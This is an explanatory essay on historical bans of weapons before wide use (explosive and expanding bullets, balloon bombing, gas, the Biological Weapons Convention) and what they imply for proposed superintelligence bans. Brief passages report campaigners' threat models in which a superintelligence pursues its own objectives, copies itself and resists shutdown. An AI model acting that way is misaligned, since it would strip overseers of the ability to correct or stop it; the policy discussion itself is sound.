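# Precedents for banning a technology before it is built

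## What it means to ban a technology in advance, and why superintelligence campaigners cite past bans

A preemptive ban is a legal prohibition that governments adopt before a technology is in general use, whether or not prototypes exist. Several are in force. Dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of children before anyone had shown that it could be done. In 1995 states agreed not to fight with lasers designed to blind people, although engineers had already built some. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) fits the definition more loosely, because several armies had already made the weapons it forbids.

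People who want governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, argue that because governments have forbidden other dangerous technologies early, they can forbid this one too. One good case is enough to prove that states can ban a technology early. But to show that a ban on superintelligence would hold, campaigners need past cases that resemble it in whatever made those bans hold.

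*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom. More than 70 British MPs and peers then asked their government to back MP Alex Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

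### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Statement names no body to judge whether either condition has been met.

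The petition's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, describing it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at two thirds of such tasks would meet the second definition but not the first. The difference hardly matters for a petition, but legislators writing a ban would have to choose between the two.

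The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also signed, said in the press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety, a separate research group, reported it as a call for a moratorium. The Center's label fits, because a moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, with a fixed end date or stated conditions for lifting it.

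### How advocates use the precedents

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was citing past bans before the Statement. In March 2023 its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. "Society has hit pause on other technologies", it argued, and a footnote gave four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that descendants inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a germ more dangerous) and eugenics. The first two come close to being precedents for banning a technology before it is built. Eugenics does not, because governments in several countries sterilised people under eugenic laws for decades before they stopped. Gain-of-function research was also under way when the US government paused funding for some of it in 2014.

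A legal paper, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), similarly lists human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as "positive examples of red lines". Chemical weapons are an odd example here too, since armies used gas on a vast scale in the First World War.

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the broader claim that humanity is good at slowing technology down, often too good. They point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every American state makes hair stylists pass a licensing exam. These examples show that states can regulate an existing activity, but they show much less about stopping something from coming into existence.

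The same website's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for preventing the development of dangerous new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites it for the same purpose. But the protocol's first article prohibits states from using or transferring such lasers, not from developing them. The annotations to the draft treaty acknowledge that the protocol's language is not meant to prevent anyone from testing such a system or making one by accident. The draft treaty would therefore go further, barring its parties from activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence.

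Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, relies mostly on the precedent of nuclear weapons. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower its security forces. It also argues that a ban would be enforceable because advanced AI, like the bomb, depends on a large and traceable industry: one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines for making them, and satellites can monitor the data centres. Miotti adds that people who call an agreement hopeless said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, yet "there has been no nuclear detonation in conflict since 1945".

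That last step is evidence only of restraint among states that already have the weapon. Treaties have a mixed record of keeping other states from getting it, as the annotations to the draft treaty say: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. The world could survive a few failures of that kind, but the drafters hold that it would not survive a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere.

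Miotti's *The AI Ban We Need*, published in TIME, also cites the ozone hole as a threat that the world stopped by acting together, and *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Miotti, draws comparisons with tobacco regulation. Neither comparison involves a ban in advance, because ozone-destroying chemicals and cigarettes were both on mass sale for decades before governments acted. Both are precedents for beating an established industry, which campaigners against AI companies may also have to do. In September 2026, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

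Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, uses the nuclear comparison more as a warning. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Browne credits the world's escape from nuclear war partly to luck. Browne adds that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If that is right, the case for a ban is stronger than it was for the bomb, but there is also reason to doubt that methods which worked on the bomb would work on superintelligence.

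### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer that no past ban resembles the proposed ban on superintelligence. In each case, they say, the technology was too expensive, it did little that existing tools could not do, or nobody capable of building it was trying to, so the ban did not cause its absence. They often cite nuclear weapons in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station them there, and no state is known to have done so. But a submarine can hide and bring its missiles close to the target, while a satellite follows a predictable path in full view, so sceptics argue that generals did not much want orbital weapons anyway.

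According to the Statement's preamble, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence, whereas no company with comparable resources ever set out to clone people. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing the company as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company".

The reply is strong, but it oversimplifies the history. Soldiers did see some use in orbital attack. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union fielded a missile designed to fly only part of an orbit, which kept it within the wording of the treaty. Manufacturers also had blinding lasers to sell before the protocol.

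Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute the premise that demand is fixed. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that no government would race to build a machine that it expected to kill its own citizens. They grant that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power against a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are badly wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether governments will come to regard superintelligence as lethal to its owner. If they do, the low demand that sceptics think explains past bans could appear here as well. Past bans on unwanted weapons are a poor guide if governments instead see superintelligence as a prize with some risk attached.

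### How far along a technology can be

A technology can be banned at any of five stages. The atomic bomb, the campaigners' favourite comparison, passed through all five.

| Stage | What exists | The atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A described possibility that nobody has shown to work | Leo Szilard conceives of a nuclear chain reaction, 1933 |
| Laboratory demonstration | Proof of the central effect under controlled conditions | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium, 1938 |
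| Prototype | A working example of the whole device | The Trinity test, July 1945 |
| Production | Manufacture in numbers | The American stockpile grows in the late 1940s |
| Use | Employment for the intended purpose | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 |

The stages need not come in order. The United States used an atomic bomb three weeks after first testing one, well before it had a stockpile. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, after five states had tested nuclear weapons. It was not preemptive for those five, but it was for most other members, which had never built a bomb and promised not to.

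The stage at which a technology is banned affects how hard the ban is to write and to pass. A ban at the idea stage is easier to pass because no factory has to close and no army has to give anything up, but it is harder to write because the technology doesn't exist yet. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, for example, defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. A technology already in production is easier to define, but it has owners who may oppose a ban.

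### Use bans, development bans and moratoria

A use ban forbids using a technology, while a development ban also forbids researching, making or keeping it. Breaches of a use ban on a weapon tend to happen on a battlefield, where there are witnesses. A state can breach a development ban in a laboratory, where cheating is harder to see.

Campaigners against superintelligence want a development ban because, as they describe it, a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives once it existed, so its owner would have no later chance to refrain from using it. A laser, by contrast, blinds nobody until a soldier fires it. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025), who heads FLI, proposes prohibiting a runaway to superintelligence but only managing the powerful general systems that already exist. Aguirre argues that prohibitions need definitions as crisp as possible and practical means of verification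 and enforcement. The draft treaty relies on hardware for this precision. It would require monitoring of any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of AI processor, and would presume that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits was aimed at superintelligence.

Moratoria differ in how they end. FLI's 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. When a fixed term runs out, the activity may resume unless somebody renews the halt. The 2025 Statement has no end date, so the halt would last until somebody showed that its conditions had been met. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* quotes a similar proposal to ban cloning until there was societal agreement and persuasive evidence of safety. Those are nearly the Statement's two conditions. The proposal's backers did not want cloning to become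 legal "simply because a ban was not renewed".

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A country can ban a technology by its own law, and Browne wants Britain to do this first and then build a coalition. Aguirre observes that developers can generally get around a purely national ban by moving abroad, which explains the interest in treaties.

A treaty becomes binding in steps. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but binds nobody. Governments then sign it, after which they should not act to defeat its purpose. Each state then ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications its text requires, and binds only the states that have ratified it. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states, and entered into force in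 1970.

Some treaties are frameworks to which states add further treaties, called protocols. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is one, and each of its protocols covers a particular kind of weapon. The CCW entered into force in 1983 and had 128 parties as of 2024. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. The parties work by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol or hold out for weaker wording.

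States that stay outside a treaty are generally not bound by it, and members can often leave. The NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its own in 2003. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty tries to close both gaps. It would deny AI chips to states that did not join, and a majority vote would decide a technical limit if the governing council could not reach consensus within 24 hours. These rules would speed up decisions and make the treaty stricter, but they would also require powerful states to accept being outvoted on national security, which they seldom do.

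Governments can also issue declarations, which carry political weight but are not legally binding. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

### What to ask of each precedent

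Whether a past ban helps the campaigners' case depends on details that a list of banned things leaves out. The answers to six questions provide those details.

1. How far along was the technology? A ban on an idea and a ban on a weapon already in production are different achievements.
2. How much did capable actors want it? For weapons this is military utility, the advantage that armed forces expect, which may differ from the advantage they would get. For other technologies it is mostly money or prestige.
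3. Could lawmakers separate the forbidden thing from what stayed legal? This is hardest with dual-use technologies, which have both permitted and forbidden applications.
4. Could others see cheating? Verification may rest on inspections, on declarations by the parties or on satellites.
5. Who could build it? A ban that has to restrain three governments is a different undertaking from one that has to restrain every competent laboratory.
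6. What happened afterwards? If nobody built the thing, the ban may have been the reason, or nobody may have wanted to.

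## Explosive bullets in 1868 and bombing from balloons in 1899

The first modern treaty against a particular weapon concerned exploding bullets. In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that it could be used to blow up enemy ammunition wagons. By 1867 a modified version would also explode inside a human body. The Russian government did not want to use the modified bullet or let anyone else benefit from it, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

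The weapon already existed. Hunters had shot big game with cruder explosive bullets since the 1820s. Russia had developed military versions, and several other armies, including those of Prussia and Austria, had followed (Keefer, 2014, *‘Explosive Missals’*). The British army had its own, and its inventor thought general adoption "as inevitable as was the universal adoption of the improved rifle". But no army had yet used such bullets against soldiers on a large scale.

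### The St Petersburg Declaration

In May 1868 Tsar Alexander II's government asked other states to join it in giving up explosive bullets. Russia hoped to settle the matter by letter, but Prussia proposed a wider discussion of cruel weapons, and Russia hosted a conference in St Petersburg that autumn.

The delegates first had to decide which projectiles the ban would cover. Russia wanted to keep explosive bullets for use against wagons. That would have required either a bullet that exploded on hitting wood but not flesh, or trusting soldiers to fire the right round at the right target in the middle of a battle. The conference rejected both ideas and banned every explosive or inflammable projectile lighter than 400 grammes. Rifle bullets weighed far less than that and artillery shells weighed more, so the limit was easy to apply and did not affect artillery.

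Britain was the most reluctant participant. It had a small army and a large industry, and its diplomats feared any rule that might slow the development of weapons in general. They were willing to give up this one bullet but would not accept a broad principle, because nobody could guess what future weapons would look like. Britain agreed to attend only on the understanding that discussion would be limited to the bullet.

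The preamble to the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* still states the principle that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond that aim. Another clause allows the parties to meet again when science produces new weapons.

Nineteen states became parties, nearly all of them European. The declaration bound them only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if a state outside it joined the fighting. Britain had pressed for this restriction, which left it free to fire explosive bullets at the peoples it fought in its colonies. Keefer concludes that the purpose cannot have been humanitarian, because diplomats who thought the wounds excessive would have had no reason to limit the ban to each other, and the Geneva Convention of 1864, on the care of wounded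 soldiers, had no such limit. That is probably too strong, since a government can think a weapon cruel and still not want to give it up while its enemies can use it. But the restriction does show that the parties gave up the bullet only in wars where their enemies had to give it up too.

The inventor's prediction was wrong. Belligerents accused each other of using explosive bullets in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, and similar charges followed in the Boer War of 1880–81, but the bullets never became standard infantry ammunition. Major General John Ardagh, who represented Britain at the next round of talks, thought the ban had lasted because the weapon had never become tactically important. Later events support his view. When airmen found that explosive and incendiary bullets were good at bringing down aircraft, the jurists who drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 made an exception for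 them.

### Three bans at The Hague

In 1898 another tsar, Nicholas II, called a conference on armaments. His motives were partly financial. Germany and Austria-Hungary had bought quick-firing artillery, and the cost of matching them would have wrecked the Russian budget, according to *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026). In a circular reprinted in *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (Scott, 1915), Russia proposed to forbid new firearms "of every description", new explosives, submarine torpedo boats and warships with rams.

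The delegates who met at The Hague in 1899 adopted almost none of this. They agreed instead on three short declarations, each forbidding one way of fighting. All three copied the St Petersburg formula and applied only in wars among the parties.

| | Bombs from balloons | Asphyxiating gas | Expanding bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the technology in 1899 | Balloons existed but could not aim | No gas shell in service | In production, and in use by Britain |
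| Length of the ban | Five years | Indefinite | Indefinite |
| Great powers outside it at first | Britain | Britain, United States | Britain, United States |
| What followed | Lapsed in 1905; the main air powers refused to renew it | Collapsed in the First World War | Britain joined in 1907; the ban largely held |

The ban that worked best was thus the one on a weapon already in service, which counts against the view that earlier bans are always better.

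### Balloons and aeroplanes

The delegates knew so little about flying weapons that they discussed kites as well as balloons. They objected to balloon bombing mainly because it was inaccurate, and many expected steerable airships to fix that within a few years, so they made the ban temporary. The ban, *Declaration (IV,1)* of the Hague conference, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include the aeroplane, which nobody had yet flown.

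Ardagh opposed even this, arguing that most deaths in the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870–71 had come from hunger, so accurate bombing from the air might save lives by making a city surrender sooner. Lord Wolseley, the head of the British army, wanted to experiment with dropping bombs from balloons, because better weapons could make up for a lack of men. Britain refused to ratify the ban.

The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's register of parties, Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Russia and Japan, both parties, had been at war for the last year and a half of the term, but neither had an aircraft that could have done much damage, and the ban's members had given up almost nothing by keeping it.

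When a second conference met at The Hague in 1907, airships had improved and governments' positions had changed. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper dispatch from the conference, reported that Lord Reay, for Britain, now said that land and sea were enough to fight over and that it would be better to leave the air free. Thirty states supported Belgium's proposal, five opposed it, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany was among the thirty, but only on condition that everyone agreed, so its vote did not commit it to the ban.

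The conference adopted a new declaration, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join it. Another lagen.nu entry, *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, records that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify. In 1910 the American lawyer Arthur Kuhn attributed the refusals of France, Germany and Italy to the lead that each had built up in aeronautics. Britain had switched to supporting the ban because aircraft threatened to fly over the navy on which its security rested. British governments kept seeking limits on bombing into the 1930s, and did not see at first how much aircraft could add to their own defences.

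So a state's view of a ban depended on who it thought would win the race to develop the weapon. The leading states turned away from the ban because they expected the weapon to be useful in war, while a great power that feared falling behind supported the ban for the same reason.

The renewed ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which Scott thought should have met in 1915. The conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is formally still in force. It has had very little effect, because it never bound the states most likely to bomb each other. In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian airman in Libya carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. Italy had not joined the declaration, so the bombing did not violate it. By the end of the First World War, every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities.

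In 1923 a commission of jurists drew up the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which forbade bombing to terrorise civilians or to destroy private property of no military character, but no government put them into force. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether. Critics answered that a ban would achieve little while civil aviation remained, because a country could convert its airliners into bombers. Britain also backed limits on bombing but wanted an exception, similar to the St Petersburg exemption of 1868, for "police purposes" in remote regions, by which it meant its own air operations against colonial rebels.

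The states leading in military aircraft around 1907 chose not to be bound by a ban just as battle-ready aircraft seemed imminent. They had accepted one in 1899, when they had nothing to give up, but only for five years. This history counts against the popular view, which Renic argues for in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that the best chance of regulating autonomous weapons comes when a battle-ready version seems imminent.

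### Gas

No army had a gas shell in service in 1899. The American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected to the gas ban because, without a working shell, nobody could yet show that gas was inhumane or unnecessarily cruel. He also found it illogical to forbid suffocating men with gas while allowing torpedoes, which could drown a whole crew at night.

The first objection applies to every preemptive ban. Nobody can demonstrate the effects of a weapon that does not exist, and once it has been used in battle, it is too late to ban it preemptively. Supporters of a ban therefore have to compare the weapon to something familiar, as opponents of gas could by citing the old rule against poison. Mahan's torpedo comparison was the same kind of argument, used against a ban.

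Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* that spread gas lists France and Germany as parties from 1900 and Britain from 1907. Most people on the eve of the First World War thought chemical weapons immoral, according to *Persistent Fire*, a book from the US National Defense University's press.

The German army still released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, opening cylinders and letting the wind carry the gas. Because the ban mentioned only projectiles, Germany's defenders could say that Germany had complied with its wording. Hardly anyone on the Allied side accepted that. The Literary Digest's *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915) quoted a bishop who called gas "a most damnable invention". But the Allies soon used it themselves. Cylinders proved dangerous to the side using them. Near Hulluch in the spring of 1916, the wind changed and blew German gas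 back, causing 1,100 casualties. Shells depended less on the wind, and both sides fired gas shells in great numbers, although the declaration plainly forbade them. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, by 1918 front-line soldiers lived in a permanent haze of gas and regarded it as one more nuisance, like rats and rain.

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* ceased to apply in a war among its parties once a state outside it joined the fighting. The United States had never joined the declaration, so its entry into the First World War in 1917 ended any legal force the ban still had in that war.

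### Expanding bullets

In the 1890s European armies were changing to smaller, faster bullets with a hard metal jacket. British officers who fought on India's north-western frontier complained that these passed through a man without stopping him. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded with a bullet whose soft lead core was exposed at the tip, so that it expanded on impact and tore a much larger wound. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva describes the dum-dum as a weapon banned before wide use. That is true of wars between European armies, but Britain had already used expanding bullets in colonial wars in India and Sudan.

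The ban on dum-dum bullets came as much from a press scandal as from diplomacy. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, trace it to lurid coverage of the wounds. Some of the evidence was poor. The best-known medical tests, by the German surgeon Paul von Bruns, used a different bullet with more lead exposed. The American delegate William Crozier complained that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without proof, and Ardagh made the same point. But Keefer shows that Ardagh kept quiet about other British bullets, made for European wars, that behaved much like the one in the tests.

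Ardagh defended the dum-dum at the conference on openly racial grounds, saying that a "civilized" soldier would lie down when hit and wait for a stretcher, while a "savage" would keep charging. The Russian delegate Arthur Raffalovich replied that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Ardagh's argument was also irrelevant, because the ban applied only between its parties and would not have covered colonial wars. Keefer infers that Britain really wanted the bullets for use against Europeans, and Ardagh's private papers support this inference.

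Every delegation except the British and American voted for the ban. The Americans preferred a general rule against needless injury, since inventors could work around a precise description. The others answered that nobody would agree on what counted as needless, so they instead defined the banned bullets by their construction, as those that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", for example because the jacket leaves part of the core uncovered.

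Britain dropped its opposition within eight years. Chas finds that British newspapers which had defended the bullet in 1899 almost all stopped doing so during the Boer War of 1899–1902, when the government went back to an older type of ammunition. The Liberal government elected in 1906 wanted to be known for supporting arms control. Its military advisers still worried about facing an enemy with better bullets, and recommended joining only if everybody else did. But the harm to Britain's reputation had come to outweigh a military advantage that it could do without. Britain joined on 30 August 1907, as Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets* shows.

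The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made it a war crime to use expanding bullets in wars between states, and a 2010 amendment extended this to civil wars. The United States still has not joined the declaration and considers such bullets illegal only when they are designed to cause needless injury.

Violations have been hard to prove, because an ordinary fast bullet can also leave a wound that looks explosive. This made it easy to accuse an enemy of using "dum-dum" bullets, as both sides did in the First World War. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, notes that outside war, hunters and police forces adopted the bullets and most pistols came to fire them. The ban therefore limited the bullets' use in war but did not stop the technology from spreading, so it offers only limited encouragement to campaigners who want a ban on developing superintelligence.

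### Does a failed ban leave anything behind?

Some scholars of international relations argue that early bans should be judged both by their effect on the weapon in question and by how later lawmakers used them, rather than simply classed as successes or failures. Their reason is that international law builds on itself. Once states have accepted that a weapon is a matter for law, they seldom stop treating it as one, and opponents of a new weapon can appeal to the most similar existing rule.

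The bullets are their best evidence, because people at the time openly reasoned this way. Members of the British Parliament complained in 1898 that the dum-dum bullet violated the spirit of the St Petersburg Declaration, although the bullet contained no explosive. At The Hague, the chairman of the commission on the bullets reminded Britain that the proposed wording resembled what it had approved in 1868. The second ban came about thirty years after the first, and it held.

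The case is weaker for gas but still decent. In 1925 states agreed to a new ban on its use that, unlike the earlier one, was not limited to projectiles. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation, which would have existed without any treaty, explains at least part of that restraint.

Bombing is a hard test for the argument, but its defenders can point to a series of rules. The 1907 conference added the words "by whatever means" to its ban on attacking undefended towns, to cover attack from the air. The League of Nations cited the unratified 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s. Governments promised at the start of the Second World War to spare civilians. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the 1923 rules as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings. In 1977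 states finally agreed on formal rules for attacking targets on land from the air, in an addition to the Geneva Conventions.

That was 78 years after the balloon declaration. In between, German and Italian aircraft destroyed much of Guernica, American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night, and two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The early rules did oblige governments to explain themselves. When French aircraft first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, France said that the factories were making poison gas. But giving an excuse shows only that a government knows of the rule, and the rules did not prevent the bombing.

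It is also hard to say how much the 1977 rules owed to 1899. The bombing of cities gave lawmakers a strong reason to act, and they might well have written similar rules without the balloon declaration. Very little could count against the argument that failed bans lay the foundation for better law, since any better law that follows is taken as support. Early wording can also do harm. Commanders could argue that any city with anti-aircraft guns was a fair target because the rule protected "undefended" towns, and Germany used the reference to projectiles as its excuse at Ypres.

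The argument that a failed ban might help somebody write a better one later is most convincing where failure was survivable and the next attempt came soon. The wait can be long. After 1899, no treaty banned a weapon before its use in battle until the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. If the proposed superintelligence treaty is right that the world would not survive a single failure, lessons from a failed ban would come too late. An early rule on something less final, such as the size of computing clusters, could fail and still leave time for another try.

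## The Biological Weapons Convention

The three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had all run biological weapons programmes. British scientists tested anthrax on a Scottish island during the Second World War, contaminating it so badly that it stayed closed to the public until 1990. The United States started its programme during the war, and by the late 1960s it had a factory in Arkansas and a stockpile, and had run large trials at sea. The Soviet Union had begun work in the 1920s. Japan went further than any of them, killing prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria and spreading plague in Chinese cities.

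Biological weapons had already been developed and used when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The states that had made them were renouncing an existing weapon, so the treaty was a preemptive ban only for its other members, most of which had never started a programme. By 2025 it had 189 parties.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 renewed the ban on using gas in war and extended it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". But many parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in effect it banned only first use. It also left states free to make and store the weapons. The BWC was meant to close that gap by banning their development.

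### Why Nixon gave up a working weapon

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Congress had begun to ask questions about chemical and biological weapons together. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary in the new Nixon administration, asked for a review of both.

The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates the order for the review to 28 May 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was a former colleague of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. That summer and autumn, Meselson circulated papers to officials arguing that the United States had more to lose than to gain from biological weapons.

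The review's most important step was to treat chemical and biological weapons separately. Officials wanted to keep chemical weapons to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, but they saw much less reason to keep biological ones. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill, and would limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons made by living things. The army destroyed its stockpile over the next three years (*Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology). In 1975 a Senate investigation found that CIA officers had kept a small store of shellfish toxin in defiance of the order.

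US officials doubted that biological weapons were much use in battle. Disease takes days to develop, and the weather affects where germs go, so a commander could not plan an attack around the weapons. An infectious disease might also spread to the attacker's own troops. Nixon spoke publicly of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

The United States also had nuclear weapons, which could already deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled asking him whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon answered, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

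Meselson and others added an argument about cost. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, which suited the countries that had them. Biological weapons might give poorer states comparable power at a fraction of the price, and every American advance would show those states that such weapons were feasible.

Some dispute that the weapons were of little use. The *Issues in Science and Technology* article, a review of a history of the American programme, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Trials in the 1960s had convinced many of its staff that the weapons could work over large areas. Both views can be right, because a weapon that takes days to act is little help in capturing a hill but could still threaten a city, which the United States could already do by other means.

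This partly supports sceptics of early bans, since the American government gave up a weapon it could do without. But the argument about cost counts against the sceptics. Nixon's advisers wanted the weapon to disappear partly because they thought it could become powerful in other hands. The leading air powers refused to renew the balloon ban in 1907 because they expected to benefit from bombing. In 1969 the United States was probably ahead in biological weapons too, but it expected its lead to help its rivals catch up.

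### Separating germs from gas

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, at the disarmament committee in Geneva. Until then diplomats had usually dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, as the Geneva Protocol did. The British argued that keeping the two together would delay any agreement for years. No army depended on biological weapons, but several kept large stocks of gas and would not give them up without inspections of each other's chemical industries.

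British ministers admitted that nobody could verify a biological ban in the usual way, because the same germs had peaceful uses. They thought a ban was worth the risk because biological weapons were of such doubtful value.

The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected that a treaty on biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look more acceptable and remove the pressure to ban them. In March 1971 the Soviet government dropped its objection. That August it and the United States submitted identical drafts, which left out the British text's explicit ban on use and its provision letting a state that believed itself under biological attack call for an investigation by the UN Secretary-General.

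The final treaty obliges its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, a clause meant to reassure the states that wanted gas included. Those talks lasted another two decades and led to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. An organisation with several hundred staff runs its system of declarations and inspections. The BWC was signed less than four years after the British proposal, but it has no inspectors.

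### A ban defined by purpose

The BWC's first article commits each party never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents in war.

The first part of the Biological Weapons Convention's ban is what lawyers call a general purpose criterion, a rule that forbids materials or activities by their purpose instead of listing them. Anyone holding a germ must have a peaceful reason for having that kind in that amount.

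Suppose a public health institute keeps the anthrax bacterium to make a vaccine. It grows enough for the doses it supplies, and its records show where they went. This is legal under the Convention. A second institute with the same bacterium and similar equipment would be in breach if it grew hundreds of times more than its vaccine work could require and delivered hardly any vaccine. If either institute put the bacterium into a bomb for use in war, that would be a breach whatever the quantity.

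The BWC's broad wording keeps it from going out of date as technology changes. The 1899 declaration on gas, by contrast, mentioned only projectiles, which gave Germany an excuse when it released chlorine from cylinders. The BWC covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and its parties have repeatedly confirmed that it applies to artificial organisms as well as natural ones. In August 2026 the Brazilian diplomat chairing talks on the treaty drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The treaty already forbids making such viruses as weapons, and it would also apply to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

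The rule's weakness is that it depends on purpose, which nobody can see. The equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Some specialists have therefore concluded that true verification may be impossible.

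The convention lets a government keep dangerous germs for "protective" purposes, such as testing masks and vaccines, but its rivals may suspect that this work is a cover for a weapons program. Article I does not mention research, so a state can do a great deal of it before anyone could say that it had begun to develop a weapon.

### Stocks, laws and complaints

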